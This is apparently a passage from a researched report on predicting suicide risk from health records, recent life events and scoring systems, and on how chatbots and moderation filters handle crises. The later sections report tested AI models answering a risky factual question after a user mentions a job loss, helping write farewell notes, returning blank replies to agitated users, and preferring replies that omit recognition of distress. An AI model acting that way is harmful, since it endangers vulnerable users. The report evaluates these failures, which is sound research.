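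A suicidal history may also be invisible because software doesn't read the part of the file that records it. Coon and colleagues used software to search clinicians' written notes as well as diagnostic codes for signs of suicidality. In earlier work, adding the notes identified 32.5% more people with a history than codes alone. If the same held for these 2,769 people, using codes alone would have moved about 350 of them into the "no history" group, raising it from 48% to 61% of the total. A model that reads only structured data, such as the first REACH VET, could miss a suicidal history recorded only in a clinician's notes.

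People without a past attempt are also not necessarily impulsive. *Delineating impulsivity-based pathways to suicide deaths* sorted 391 people who had died by suicide into three profiles. The largest, with 178 people (45.5%), consisted mostly of people with no past attempt and had the lowest levels of impulsivity and aggression. All but one of its members were men. Some of them may have planned for a long time without any record showing it.

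### Thoughts that nobody heard about

Asking people directly about suicidal thoughts identifies fewer than half of those who later die by suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded both suicidal ideation and later suicide. About 41% of those who died had expressed suicidal ideation. The figure was 46% in psychiatric settings but only 22% in general practice, the military and other non-psychiatric settings.

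This is the meta-analysis behind Undark's statement that about 60% of people who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts to a doctor. "Denied" is too strong, because the studies recorded that people had not expressed such thoughts at some earlier time, and most gave little detail about how anyone had asked. Many assessments took place years before the death, and the average follow-up in the studies that tracked a group forward was 9.1 years. McHugh and colleagues think it likely that the thoughts often emerged closer to the death. Results from individual studies ranged from 0% to 97%.

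People who disclose their intent rarely tell a clinician. In the 2023 death records, 20.8% of people were known to have told someone that they intended to end their life, and most of these had told a partner or another relative. Only 428 people, about 1% of those with known circumstances, had told a health care worker, and 378 had disclosed it through social media or other electronic means. These numbers are minimums, because investigators can count only the disclosures they find out about.

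The case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died in February 2025 at 29, shows how much observers can differ in what they know about the same person. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November she had used the word depression. But neither they nor her closest friend knew how serious it was, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. Months after her death, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of ChatGPT conversations on Rottenberg's laptop, in which she had confided her suicidal thoughts. The chatbot had suggested the US 988 crisis line, but it is unclear whether she contacted it.

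Her death shocked the people closest to her, although the conversations went back months. A system limited to what her therapist knew would have had no suicidal history to use, while one with access to the conversations would have had a long history.

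## Whether knowing about recent events improves prediction

There is fairly good evidence that events such as Paul's partner leaving him this morning raise the risk of suicidal behaviour within days. There is much less evidence that recent information improves a prediction model, partly because researchers have mostly tested recent information about people's medical care, which may reveal little about the rest of their lives.

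### Events and the days that follow them

Scott, Malcolm and colleagues (2025), in *Interpersonal and targeted rejection life stressors are proximal risk factors*, followed 143 adults aged 18 to 35 who were in mental health care and had had suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the previous four months. At the start and every four months for a year, interviewers reviewed the preceding four months with each participant, using a calendar and often the participant's own texts and emails to fix dates. They asked about life events before suicidal thoughts and behaviour, so that memories of a crisis would not influence the account of what had led up to it.

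People in distress may also remember events as worse than they were. The interviewers therefore prepared an account of each event that left out the participant's feelings, diagnoses and suicidal history. Two to four raters, who knew none of these things, scored from 1 to 5 how stressful the event would be for a typical person in the same circumstances. They also sorted the events by type. An event counted as a targeted rejection if someone clearly meant to reject the participant, nobody else was directly affected, and the participant lost a relationship or some social standing. A break-up or a dismissal would usually qualify, but friends drifting apart would not. Of 1,989 events, 99 were targeted rejections.

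The analysis was "within-person", meaning it compared each participant's days with the same participant's other days. Stable factors such as genes or childhood experience therefore can't explain the results. The researchers also adjusted for suicidal thoughts or behaviour on the previous day.

Every type of event was associated with more suicidal thinking on the same day, but none was associated with more on the next. Targeted rejection was the only type associated with more suicidal behaviour (preparations as well as attempts) on both the same day and the next. The next-day result is more persuasive because nobody recorded whether the event or the behaviour came first within a day.

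Scott and colleagues write that each step up in the severity of a targeted rejection raised the chance of suicidal behaviour by 60%. That overstates it a little. Their figure turns odds ratios into probabilities with the formula odds / (1 + odds), and 0.60 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.5, so the odds rose by about half. Participants had suicidal behaviour on 104 of 64,731 days, or about one day in 620. If a step means one point on the severity scale, a rejection with the top rating of 5 would multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and bring the risk for that day to roughly one in 80. (The text also describes the step as a standard deviation, but targeted rejections were so rare that an ordinary break-up would then be about 25 steps, which gives absurd results.)

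The estimate is fragile. At the ordinary rate, about 0.16 of the 99 rejections would fall on the same day as suicidal behaviour by chance. A fivefold increase would still give fewer than one, so the finding probably rests on a handful of days. An independent rater agreed only moderately well with the team about which events were targeted rejections, and five in six participants were women. All of them had recently had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so the study can't show how a break-up would affect someone like Paul.

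Courtney Bagge and colleagues used a case-crossover design, in which each patient serves as their own comparison. They asked hospital patients who had attempted suicide about the six hours before the attempt and the same six hours on the previous day. Bad interpersonal events were more common in the hours before the attempt, as were drinking alcohol, telling others about suicidal thoughts, putting personal affairs in order, and growing feelings of emptiness or of being a burden. The design is good at showing what changed just before an attempt. But because every patient in the study had attempted suicide, it can't provide a figure that a triage system would need, which is how many people go through the same changes and never attempt suicide.

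The clearest evidence about a single kind of event comes from Swedish national registers covering more than six million people. *Suicide and cardiovascular death after a cancer diagnosis* (2012), by Fang Fang and colleagues at the Karolinska Institutet, reports that newly diagnosed cancer patients died by suicide at 12.6 times the rate of people without cancer during the first week, and at 3.1 times the rate over the first year. The Hospitalist quotes Fang as saying that pre-existing psychiatric conditions did not explain the spike, which was larger for cancers with a poor prognosis. The spike came too early for treatment or the progress of the disease to be a likely cause, so the news itself was probably responsible for much of it.

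According to NEJM Clinician, however, 29 of the roughly 530,000 people diagnosed with cancer during the study died by suicide in the first week afterward, or about one in 18,000. A hospital could use the result to offer support to every new cancer patient, but not to identify which patients were in danger.

### What happens when a model gets more recent data

Simon and colleagues' 2018 outpatient model treated time crudely, in three overlapping windows. Susan Shortreed, Simon and colleagues later tested whether finer timing would help, in *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (2023). They used 25.8 million visits by about three million people, and built some 1,500 predictors describing when, how often and at what changing rate patients had received diagnoses, prescriptions, appointments and mental health assessments over the previous five years. They then compared the old model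 with logistic regression on the new predictors, and with more flexible methods that can find complicated patterns. The AUC barely moved for visits to mental health specialists:

| Outcome after the visit | 2018 model, about 100 predictors | Logistic regression, detailed timing | Best combination of methods, detailed timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt within 90 days | 0.848 | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| Attempt within 30 days | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.867 |
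| Death within 90 days | 0.823 | 0.815 | 0.837 |

The middle column is the fairest test of timing, because it changes the predictors and keeps the type of model nearly the same. It shows almost no gain for attempts and a small loss for deaths. The gains in the last column are real but small. Of the 29,910 test visits followed by an attempt within 90 days, the 2018 model placed about 4,790 in the 1% of visits it ranked riskiest, and the best new model placed about 5,440. The comparison may slightly favor the 2018 model, since some of the test visits were also used to build it.

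All of these predictors came from health care, mostly mental health care. They would distinguish a patient who started a new antidepressant twelve days ago from one who started it eighty days ago, but they would not reflect a marriage that ended yesterday. Shortreed and colleagues acknowledge that other predictors, such as negative life events or financial transactions, might have made a meaningful difference.

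Shortreed and colleagues also offer a reason to doubt that knowing about recent events improves prediction. A Swedish model, described in *Predicting suicide attempt or suicide death*, included the employment, education and criminal offences of patients and their parents. Its best AUC for attempts within 90 days was 0.882, compared with 0.858 in the US data, a difference Shortreed and colleagues call minimal. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because the two countries differ in their patients, records and health services, and because knowing that someone is unemployed is different from knowing that they have just lost their job.

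Another way to test recency is to hide the latest part of a patient's record and measure how much accuracy falls. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017), in *Predicting Risk of Suicide Attempts Over Time Through Machine Learning*, did this with the records of 5,167 adults at Vanderbilt University Medical Center who had a diagnostic code for self-injury. Two experts judged from the files that 3,250 had attempted suicide and that the other 1,917 had injured themselves by accident, without suicidal intent or for unknown reasons. The researchers built eight models. One used the record up to two years before the attempt, another up to a week before it, and the rest used cutoffs in between. For the comparison group, they counted back from the last recorded visit.

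The AUC rose from 0.80 with a two-year gap to 0.84 with a one-week gap, though not steadily, since it was 0.83 at one year and 0.81 at six and three months. For people making a first attempt, it rose from 0.75 to 0.82. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin point out that more data had naturally built up by the later dates, so some of the gain may come from having a longer record. They also note that the records held no information on events that might trigger an attempt, such as a job loss.

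The Vanderbilt study has a more serious problem in how it measured accuracy. Its models were random forests, which combine the votes of hundreds of decision trees. To correct for overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data, the researchers repeatedly drew a random sample of patients, trained a model on it and tested that model on the full set. Such a sample contains about 63% of the original patients, so most of the patients in each test had also been in the training data. Jacobucci, Littlefield and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Inflated Prediction Performance*, used simulated and real data to show that this method greatly inflates results for flexible models such as random forests. When they validated the models properly, machine learning had no advantage over linear models. In the Vanderbilt data, ordinary logistic regression scored 0.68 with a two-year gap and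 0.66 with a one-week gap, so it gained nothing from the later records.

In *Predicting Imminent Suicidal Thoughts and Nonfatal Attempts*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) questioned people directly instead of using health records. They recruited 1,021 people around the world who were at high risk because of suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and assessed them at the start and after 3, 14 and 28 days. More than 90% took part each time. Factors measured three days before an attempt did not predict it much better than factors in older studies that followed people for years, even when they included commonly cited warning signs. This counts against the argument that the older studies predicted badly because of their long follow-up. A small set of factors did predict suicidal ideation fairly well. Machine learning considerably improved prediction of both outcomes, but Jacobucci and colleagues' warning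 is a reason to confirm such gains on new people.

### Asking people how they feel now

Momentary assessment can record things that never reach a clinic. Bozzay, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying momentary suicidal ideation using machine learning in patients at high-risk*, prompted 257 psychiatric patients four times a day for three weeks after they left hospital. The patients reported suicidal ideation in about one in eight of 8,412 responses. The researchers tried to identify those responses from background information collected in hospital, from the patients' other answers at the time, or from both:

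| AUC for the presence of ideation | Background only | Momentary answers only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The linear model's results suggest that a person's present state is more informative than their background, which adds little to it, while the random forest's results suggest that the two are equally useful. The random forest's high score for background alone may be misleading, because the researchers seem to have divided responses, rather than people, between the training and test data. Each patient gave about 33 responses with the same background information each time, so a flexible model could in effect identify patients from their background and learn how often each one reported ideation. It would lose this advantage with a new patient.

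The patients also said whether anything bad had happened since the last prompt. In the combined random forest, their answer ranked only 17th in importance for detecting ideation. Hopelessness at that moment came first, sadness second and the number of past suicide attempts tenth. An event probably affects suicidal thinking largely through how the person feels about it, so it may add little to a model that already includes hopelessness. The ranking method also tends to favour answers on a scale over yes-or-no answers like the one about events.

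These models recognise ideation that a person reports at the same prompt, which is easier than forecasting it and much easier than forecasting an attempt. Wang, Coppersmith and colleagues (2021), in *A Pilot Study Using Frequent Inpatient Assessments of Suicidal Thinking*, frequently asked 83 psychiatric inpatients about their suicidal thoughts during their stay, then tried to predict who would attempt suicide after discharge. A model using only information from admission predicted attempts fairly well. It improved when the researchers added each patient's average level of suicidal thinking, and again when they added how the thoughts had changed. This is the best sign so far that recent information can improve prediction of suicidal behaviour, but a study of 83 people can't have included many attempts.

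Collecting such information for months is also hard. In *Association Between Suicidal Ideation and Negative Affect*, Porras-Segovia, Pérez-Balaguer and colleagues (2026) sent a few questions a day for six months to 99 outpatients in Madrid, who answered about 29% of the time. Lasting differences between patients explained about 17% of the variation in suicidal thinking. Most of the rest came from changes in each patient's answers from day to day, although some of that may be noise because the app rotated its questions. Suicidal thinking was higher when patients reported more negative feelings or more trouble with other people.

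### Why an event can matter and still add little

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Researchers who gave health-record models more precise dates were testing the timing of care, not of break-ups or dismissals. A cancer diagnosis is one of the few bad events that enter the record on the day the patient learns of them.

Better records would solve only part of the problem, because bad events are common and suicide attempts are rare. Take the earlier example of a million people, in the version where the event multiplies anyone's risk by ten:

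| Group | People | Attempts per 100,000 that week | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, with the event | 1,000 | 200 | 2.0 |
| Flagged, without the event | 49,000 | 20 | 9.8 |
| Not flagged, with the event | 19,000 | 10 | 1.9 |
| Not flagged, without the event | 931,000 | 1 | 9.3 |

If the model received data on every event the day it happened but could still flag only 50,000 people, it would flag the same people as before. Paul's risk has risen tenfold, but it is still half that of a flagged person who has had an ordinary week. His risk would exceed that person's only if the event multiplied it by more than 20. Also flagging everyone who had the event would raise the share of attempts covered from 51% to 60%, but it would take 19,000 extra flags to cover about two more attempts.

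The same information is far more useful to a service with only 1,000 places. Picking 1,000 flagged people at random would reach about 1% of that week's attempts, while picking the 1,000 who had also had the event would reach about 9%. Knowing about events can therefore improve decisions about which people with a record need help this week, even if it does very little for people without one.

A rare event can greatly increase risk and still have little effect on AUC. In the example, the event multiplies risk by ten, and about 17% of people who attempt suicide have had it, compared with 2% of everyone else. Yet a model using only the event would have an AUC of about 0.57, not much better than guessing. Adding the event to a model with an AUC of 0.85 would raise the AUC to about 0.87, assuming that the event is unrelated to the model's scores and that the scores are bell-shaped. That gain matches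 the largest improvement Shortreed and colleagues found. So a small gain in AUC doesn't show that events hardly matter, and a prediction study may miss an effect that a within-person study finds easily.

Even warning signs stronger than a bad event are rarely followed soon by suicide. In the veterans' evaluations described earlier, direct preparations for suicide carried a hazard ratio of 4.5 for death within 30 days. Yet *Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* shows that only 23 of the roughly 10,900 evaluations that recorded such preparations preceded a suicide in that time, or about one in 475. Some of the patients may have survived because the evaluation led to help.

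### One score that counts recent events

Some developers build events into a score directly. Duica, Bran and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalized suicide risk assessment in emergency psychiatry services*, propose a scale from 0 to 100 for patients who screen positive for suicide risk in emergency care. It adds up 30 factors in five groups, each with a maximum:

- psychiatric disorders, 30 points
- personal history, such as past attempts, 25
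- hopelessness and impulsivity, 20
- acute contextual factors, such as a bereavement, an arrest or a new diagnosis, 15
- social and demographic factors, 10

A total of 25 or less counts as low risk and leads to an outpatient appointment. A total above 25 is moderate risk, and one above 75 is high risk, for which admission to a psychiatric unit is recommended. Separate alarm conditions override the total and start a crisis protocol. An event alone does not meet any of these conditions, which require something more, such as a suicide plan, intent or recent suicidal behaviour.

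Each event has a base number of points, which the system multiplies by up to 1.2 for severity and up to 1.2 for recency. The recency multiplier is 1.2 for the past week, 1.1 for 8 to 30 days ago and 1.0 for 31 to 90 days ago. A major interpersonal loss has a base of 1.297 points. If someone very close died unexpectedly this week and the patient has no other sign of risk, the score is:

1.297 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.87

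The patient would need more than 13 times as many points to leave the low-risk band. Other single factors compare as follows, with each event in the past week and at the highest severity:

| What the system knows | Points |
|---|---|
| Dismissal from a job | 0.9 |
| Unexpected death of someone very close | 1.9 |
| Life-threatening or disabling diagnosis | 2.9 |
| Conflict with public humiliation or threats | 5.6 |
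| No occupation, for any length of time | 2.2 |
| A suicide attempt four years ago, at the lowest severity | 10.2 |

Events alone cannot take someone out of the low band, because they can contribute at most 15 points. In practice the limit is lower, since the formula gives less weight to each additional event. Duica and colleagues give the example of an intoxicated man who lost his wife a week ago, had a conflict with his children that involved the police, and has serious debts and heart failure. His events add up to 11.31 points, which is about the most the formula allows in practice.

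Suppose Paul went to an emergency department this afternoon, unmarried, severely hopeless, and with suicidal thoughts but no method or plan. The loss would give him about 1.7 points, hopelessness 6.8, being male 1.4 and being unmarried 0.7, for a total of 10.6. A diagnosis of severe depression would replace the points for hopelessness and raise the total to about 22, which is still low risk. Suicidal thoughts only multiply the points for a disorder, hopelessness or impulsivity, so they would add nothing for a patient with none of these. A clinician could and should overrule such a score, and Duica and colleagues say that it is meant to support clinical judgement.

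These low numbers don't show that events matter little. Duica and colleagues based each group's maximum on their reading of the literature, without fitting it to patient data, and nobody has yet tested the score on patients. Within each group, they set a factor's points by multiplying how common it is by its odds ratio. This may be a reasonable guide to a factor's importance in a population, but it is a strange way to score one person. In their table, being a victim of violence has an odds ratio of 3.5 and adds 0.5 base points, while a major loss has an odds ratio of 1.2 and adds 1.3, because losses are more common. The odds ratio for a loss is also very uncertain, with a range of 0.5 to 3.1 that includes no effect.

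The recency multiplier also looks too weak. In the Swedish cancer study, the suicide rate in the first week after diagnosis was about four times the average for the first year. The score weights a loss this week only 1.2 times as heavily as the same loss two months ago. Duica and colleagues plan to test the score against suicide attempts and deaths over the following six months. A brief rise in risk would make up only a small part of the six-month total, so even a good result would reveal little about whether the score can identify someone in danger this week.

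## Whether chatbots and moderation filters notice a crisis that first appears as bad news

A person can tell a chatbot about a bad event within minutes of it happening, while a health record may never include it. Someone whose partner left him this morning might write that he has to move out and ask how to find a flat. A human reader would know that something important has just changed for him, but whether software reacts depends on what its developers built it to detect.

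### What a filter looks for

A moderation filter flags a message only if it fits one of a fixed set of categories. In April 2025, OpenAI's only moderation labels related to mental health were "suicide", "self-harm" and "violence", according to *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). A message that mentions only a break-up or being fired fits none of these.

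Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, published fuller definitions, which a language model then used to label messages. Their scheme has six categories of crisis. Two are suicidal ideation and anxiety crisis, and the others cover self-harm, thoughts of violence, misuse of drugs or alcohol, and dangerous risks. A seventh label, "no crisis", covers everything else. For suicidal ideation, the user has to express thoughts about wanting to die, which may show as hopelessness, a preoccupation with death or a plan. An anxiety crisis is a sudden, intense episode of panic, with symptoms such as difficulty breathing. Three invented messages from Paul would probably come out like this:

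| Message | Category under these definitions |
|---|---|
| "My partner left me this morning. How do I find a flat quickly?" | No crisis |
| "My partner left me this morning and I can't breathe." | Anxiety crisis |
| "My partner left me this morning and I don't see the point of anything now." | Suicidal ideation |

The break-up appears in all three messages and doesn't affect the category, and a diagnosis wouldn't either. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues define a crisis as an acute, time-sensitive state, distinct from longer-term disorders, so their scheme doesn't favour people with a record of them. But it can recognise a crisis only from what a person expresses, and in his first message Paul expresses only a housing problem.

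Leaving bad news out of the categories is reasonable because very few people who receive it attempt suicide. In the earlier example of a million people, 20,000 had a bad event in one week and about four of them attempted suicide. If a filter flagged everyone who mentioned such an event, about one in 5,100 of the people flagged would attempt suicide.

A filter can also react to the wrong thing. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, 2026) tested 25 models on simulated conversations with people in distress, running each conversation three times per model. Claude Fable 5 returned no text in 162 of its 2,154 attempts. These blank responses took about three seconds, compared with 17 for real answers, and 46 conversations produced them in all three runs. That suggests a fixed filter in front of the model, though Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it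 belonged to Anthropic, which makes the model, or to the service they used to access it.

Blank responses were most common in conversations with an escalating user (34.2%) and in those about distress triggered by trauma (20.7%). In the categories for suicidal ideation and suicide planning, only one attempt in 120 came back blank. Rein and colleagues conclude that the filter responds to agitation and not to danger, but some of their figures don't fit that conclusion. When they sorted the same conversations by how far the crisis had progressed, 17.8% of attempts at the planning stage were blank, compared with 2.4% at the ideation stage. Planning-stage conversations account for about 105 of the 162 blanks, so many of them must have been filed under another category, such as escalation.

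The trauma figure matters most for sudden crises, because someone who writes in great agitation about a terrible event could get no reply, while someone who calmly describes a plan gets one. The problem seems to be shrinking, since the next version, Claude Fable 5.1, returned blank replies in 1.7% of attempts. People who use the company's own app may not encounter the filter.

### A lost job and a factual question

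Moore and colleagues, a team led from Stanford University, studied whether chatbots could replace therapists. They used ten clinical guidelines and manuals to list what good therapy requires, then tested models on several items, including the rule that a therapist should not enable suicidal ideation. In the best-known test case, the user mentions losing a job and then asks a factual question. Most people ask that question for innocent reasons, but the answer could endanger someone who is suicidal.

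GPT-4o, then a current OpenAI model, answered the question, according to Moen (2026) in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, an article published by an app company. Moore and colleagues report that models, including larger and newer ones, responded inappropriately to several mental health conditions. Three weeks after the study came out, journalists from The Independent tried the same scenario on ChatGPT, which still answered without picking up any sign of distress, according to Technology Magazine's *AI Chatbots Risk Mental Health Crisis, Stanford Study Warns*.

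The case is hard for a filter because neither half of the message is alarming by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 10,000 people using a chatbot at a given moment is suicidal. Suppose also that a recent job loss multiplies the odds by 10, and that suicidal people are 100 times as likely as others to ask the question. The odds formula used earlier for risk scores then gives:

| What the message contains | Odds that the user is suicidal | Probability |
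|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| Job loss only | 10 to 9,999 | 0.1% |
| Question only | 100 to 9,999 | 1% |
| Both | 1,000 to 9,999 | 9% |

Multiplying in this way assumes that losing a job doesn't itself change how likely people are to ask the question. If that is roughly true, a system that judges each sentence separately will find two weak signs and miss the strong sign they form together.

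Even with both signs, about ten in eleven users would not be suicidal. It would be wrong to treat them all as emergencies but reasonable to hold back the answer and ask how the person is doing, which delays an untroubled user by a few seconds. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them, though clinicians once worried that such questions might do harm.

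The standard in this test is also stricter than most people would apply to a search engine. Moore and colleagues were judging the models as therapists, and a therapist who has just heard that a client lost a job would interpret the client's next question differently than a stranger would. The researchers also say their experiments cover only part of what a therapist should do and are not a benchmark.

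### Distress behind a practical request

The largest test of newer models comes from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. In August 2026 it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations, about four for each pairing of 157 invented users with 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. To make the invented users more realistic, Transluce drew on anonymised patterns that OpenAI and Anthropic had found in real chats. Automated judges scored every conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

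The newer models did much better than GPT-4o and others of its generation. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped people connect with human support. Many of the remaining failures look like the job-loss case, because the models treated the user's situation as a practical task. They would help with creative writing even when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide, and in a few cases helped write farewell notes.

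Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that "models aren't great at detecting" distress behind this kind of request. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* also reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and then write the farewell note. A test that checked only for a crisis line number would pass that reply.

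Companies often put additional safeguards in their apps, so testing the model alone might make a chatbot seem less safe than it is. Transluce also had access to study the apps, and found that the consumer chatbots were generally no safer than the versions developers use, except that they showed banners with crisis resources. It couldn't compare the oldest models this way because their makers had already withdrawn them from the apps.

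Paul's question about flats is also a practical request, and Transluce's results suggest that a current model would help him look for a flat. But they can't show how often a model would miss someone in his position, because every simulated user was already experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. Transluce's announcement also doesn't separate users whose crisis began that morning from those who had been unwell for years.

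Models also generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases in a benchmark that the company Mpathic released in May 2026, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). For the benchmark, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest for safety and helpfulness combined, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses. The models did worse on a companion benchmark about eating disorders, where users often presented the problem as dieting or fitness. A break-up mentioned in a question about housing can obscure a crisis in a similar way, though less deliberately.

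Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues reached the same conclusion about somewhat older models. They gave each of 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of mental health texts to five models three times, and had another language model rate the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies much more often than GPT-5-nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely gave them. All five handled indirect or ambiguous signs poorly and relied heavily on stock replies.

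The way the researchers sorted the messages limits what the test can show about bad news. GPT-4o-mini assigned the categories, after agreeing with human experts more closely than two other models did on a separate set of 206 messages. If it mistook a crisis for ordinary bad news, it would have labeled the message "no crisis," and the scores by category would not count it as a missed crisis. Each test input was also a single message with no history, so the researchers could not examine whether a crisis was new.

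### What DistressBench adds

*DistressBench*, published in October 2026, covers more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and sets out in detail what a good reply should contain. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations, 299 with a single message and 419 with three or more. For each one, a language model drafted a list of things that a good reply should do, and a clinician rewrote the list, added to it and gave each item a weight from 1 to 20. Three other language models then decided by majority vote whether a reply met each item:

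score = total weight of the items met / total weight of all the items

The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, scored 88.4%, and the median model scored 71.4%. Replies that the clinicians had revised scored 98.7%, though the clinicians had the list in front of them as they worked. The formula favors long replies. Muse Spark's median reply was 747 words, against 320 for the typical model, and the model fell to seventh place when Rein and colleagues adjusted for length. They acknowledge that the adjustment probably goes too far, since a crisis line number or a safety plan adds length.

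The models did much better at some parts of the task than at others:

| What a good reply does | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognises the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Points to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to calm the crisis | 46.0% | 74.6% |

Each conversation could have several items about recognition. Across all 25 models, replies met every one in 36,337 of about 53,500 scored conversations (68%). About a third of those replies still left out at least one kind of help that the clinician had asked for. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a general one where the clinician wanted a specific service.

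The 68% probably understates how often the models noticed distress. Clinicians agreed on only 75% of the recognition items, a lower rate than for any other part of the list. Rein and colleagues attribute this to their instructions, which did not specify whether a reply has to name the distress or can just act on it. A chatbot that answered Paul's question about flats and then asked whether he had someone to stay with tonight might pass with one clinician and fail with another.

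The models sometimes seem able to identify what a reply is missing but still prefer the reply without it. In a follow-up with 22 of the models, Rein and colleagues paired replies that had failed an item with replies that met it. Of the lost weight, 85% came from items where a model preferred its own reply at first but could pick out the one that met the item once shown the item's wording. Another 4% came from items where it couldn't tell the difference. For recognition items, about a third of the models' written explanations defended the omission. Part of this reflects style, because models favoured the alternative more when another model had written it. But if the pattern holds in real use, developers could improve recognition by changing which replies a model prefers, without improving its ability to detect what is missing.

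Some of the 23 categories in *DistressBench* resemble a crisis set off by an event, including distress triggered by trauma (29 conversations) and grief and loss (21), which together make up 7% of the test. The trauma conversations had the second-lowest average score, 66.1%, ahead only of self-injury without suicidal intent. The 27 conversations about chronic distress scored somewhere between 68.5% and 74.8%. Claude Fable 5's blank replies explain less than one point of the difference between the trauma and chronic distress scores.

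This is the closest any of these tests comes to comparing sudden crises with slow ones, and it suggests that sudden ones are harder. The evidence is weak because the two groups are small, each conversation has its own list of items, and trauma can trigger distress decades later. Grief can also be long-standing. Clinicians labelled each conversation by type of distress, age group, number of turns, seriousness of intent, stage and how openly the user showed distress, but not by when the trouble began or whether the user had a history.

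The test is a poor guide to Paul's situation in particular because every conversation in it is labelled with some stage of harm, from ideation through planning and action to the period afterwards. A model that treated any bad news as a possible suicide crisis would therefore lose no points for recognition, though it might lose some for being condescending. The test gives a rough idea of sensitivity and almost none of specificity.

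*DistressBench* also fixes the user's messages in advance. The best response to Paul is probably a question, and his answer would contain the most useful information, but in *DistressBench* the user's next message is the same whatever the chatbot asks. The judges also score only the final reply, so a model that asked in its first reply how the user was coping would get no credit unless it asked again at the end.

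### Tests that give the user a history

Judd and colleagues come closest to comparing a bad event with a history of suicidality. They took seven risk factors from a large meta-analysis. Five are about the past or a diagnosis: an earlier suicide attempt, earlier suicidal thoughts, earlier self-injury without suicidal intent, a psychiatric hospital stay, and depression. The other two are hopelessness and stressful life events, such as a loss. The researchers then invented five clients, each of whom mentions all seven factors, one per message, in random order.

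In July 2025, 43 clinicians and trainees played these clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, putting each statement into their own words. After every reply they marked whether the model had named the risk, shown concern, encouraged the person to seek support, given a specific resource, and invited them to keep talking. This produced 829 rated replies, of which roughly 118 would have been replies to a stressful event. For each of the five marks, the researchers fitted a model of this form:

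log-odds of a mark = a × (messages so far) + effect of the risk factor + effect of the clinician + effect of the statement

The equation has a separate term for each risk factor, so it can compare replies to a recent loss with replies to a past attempt at the same point in a conversation. Judd and colleagues found that the model responded differently depending on the risk factor. It often failed to name the risk explicitly, and it became less likely to invite further conversation as the user disclosed more.

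That last result could be due to the length of the conversation or to how worrying it became. Every new message added exactly one new risk factor, so *a* measures both effects together. If the worrying content causes the withdrawal, someone like Ines, who has a lot to disclose, would get a colder response than Paul, but if length causes it, anyone who kept talking would get a colder response.

The design is also a poor test of Paul's case. In a random order, the stressful event comes before all five pieces of history only one time in six. With five clients, that is at most one such sequence on average, so the model usually received the event after learning something of the client's troubled past. Every message also contains a risk factor, so the study has no replies to ordinary bad news for comparison. OLMo-2-32b is much weaker than the leading chatbots, and Judd and colleagues warn that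 their rates may not apply to other models.

Other tests define the simulated user by standing risk or a level of danger. SIM-VAIL, an automated audit by researchers in the UK and Australia published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, gives each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, obsessive-compulsive disorder, mania or insecure attachment. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, the researchers combined these with six conversational intents to make 30 profiles. They ran three conversations of up to ten turns between each profile and each of nine chatbots, 810 in all. They scored the replies on 13 kinds of risk and found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns of thinking.

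The University of Oxford reports that SIM-VAIL's automated scores agreed substantially with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations. It also stresses that risk may emerge gradually over many turns, which a test of single replies would miss. SIM-VAIL is therefore well suited to cases of slow decline in a vulnerable person. Its profiles vary what the user is like and what they want from the conversation, but not what happened to them that day, even though a break-up could plausibly be much more dangerous for someone with insecure attachment.

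VERA-MH, another test of how chatbots handle suicidal ideation, also uses simulated users, with ten profiles spread over four levels of risk. Rein and colleagues call it the closest instrument to their own and explain that it grades every conversation against the same list of standards. Sorting profiles by level of risk helps check whether a chatbot responds more strongly to greater danger. In *DistressBench*, models did not, averaging 70.0% for users who were planning harm and 71.9% for those who were acting on it. But two profiles can have the same level of risk for different reasons, such as a past attempt or something that happened this morning, and a chatbot may be good at noticing only one of them.

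### Simulated users and real ones

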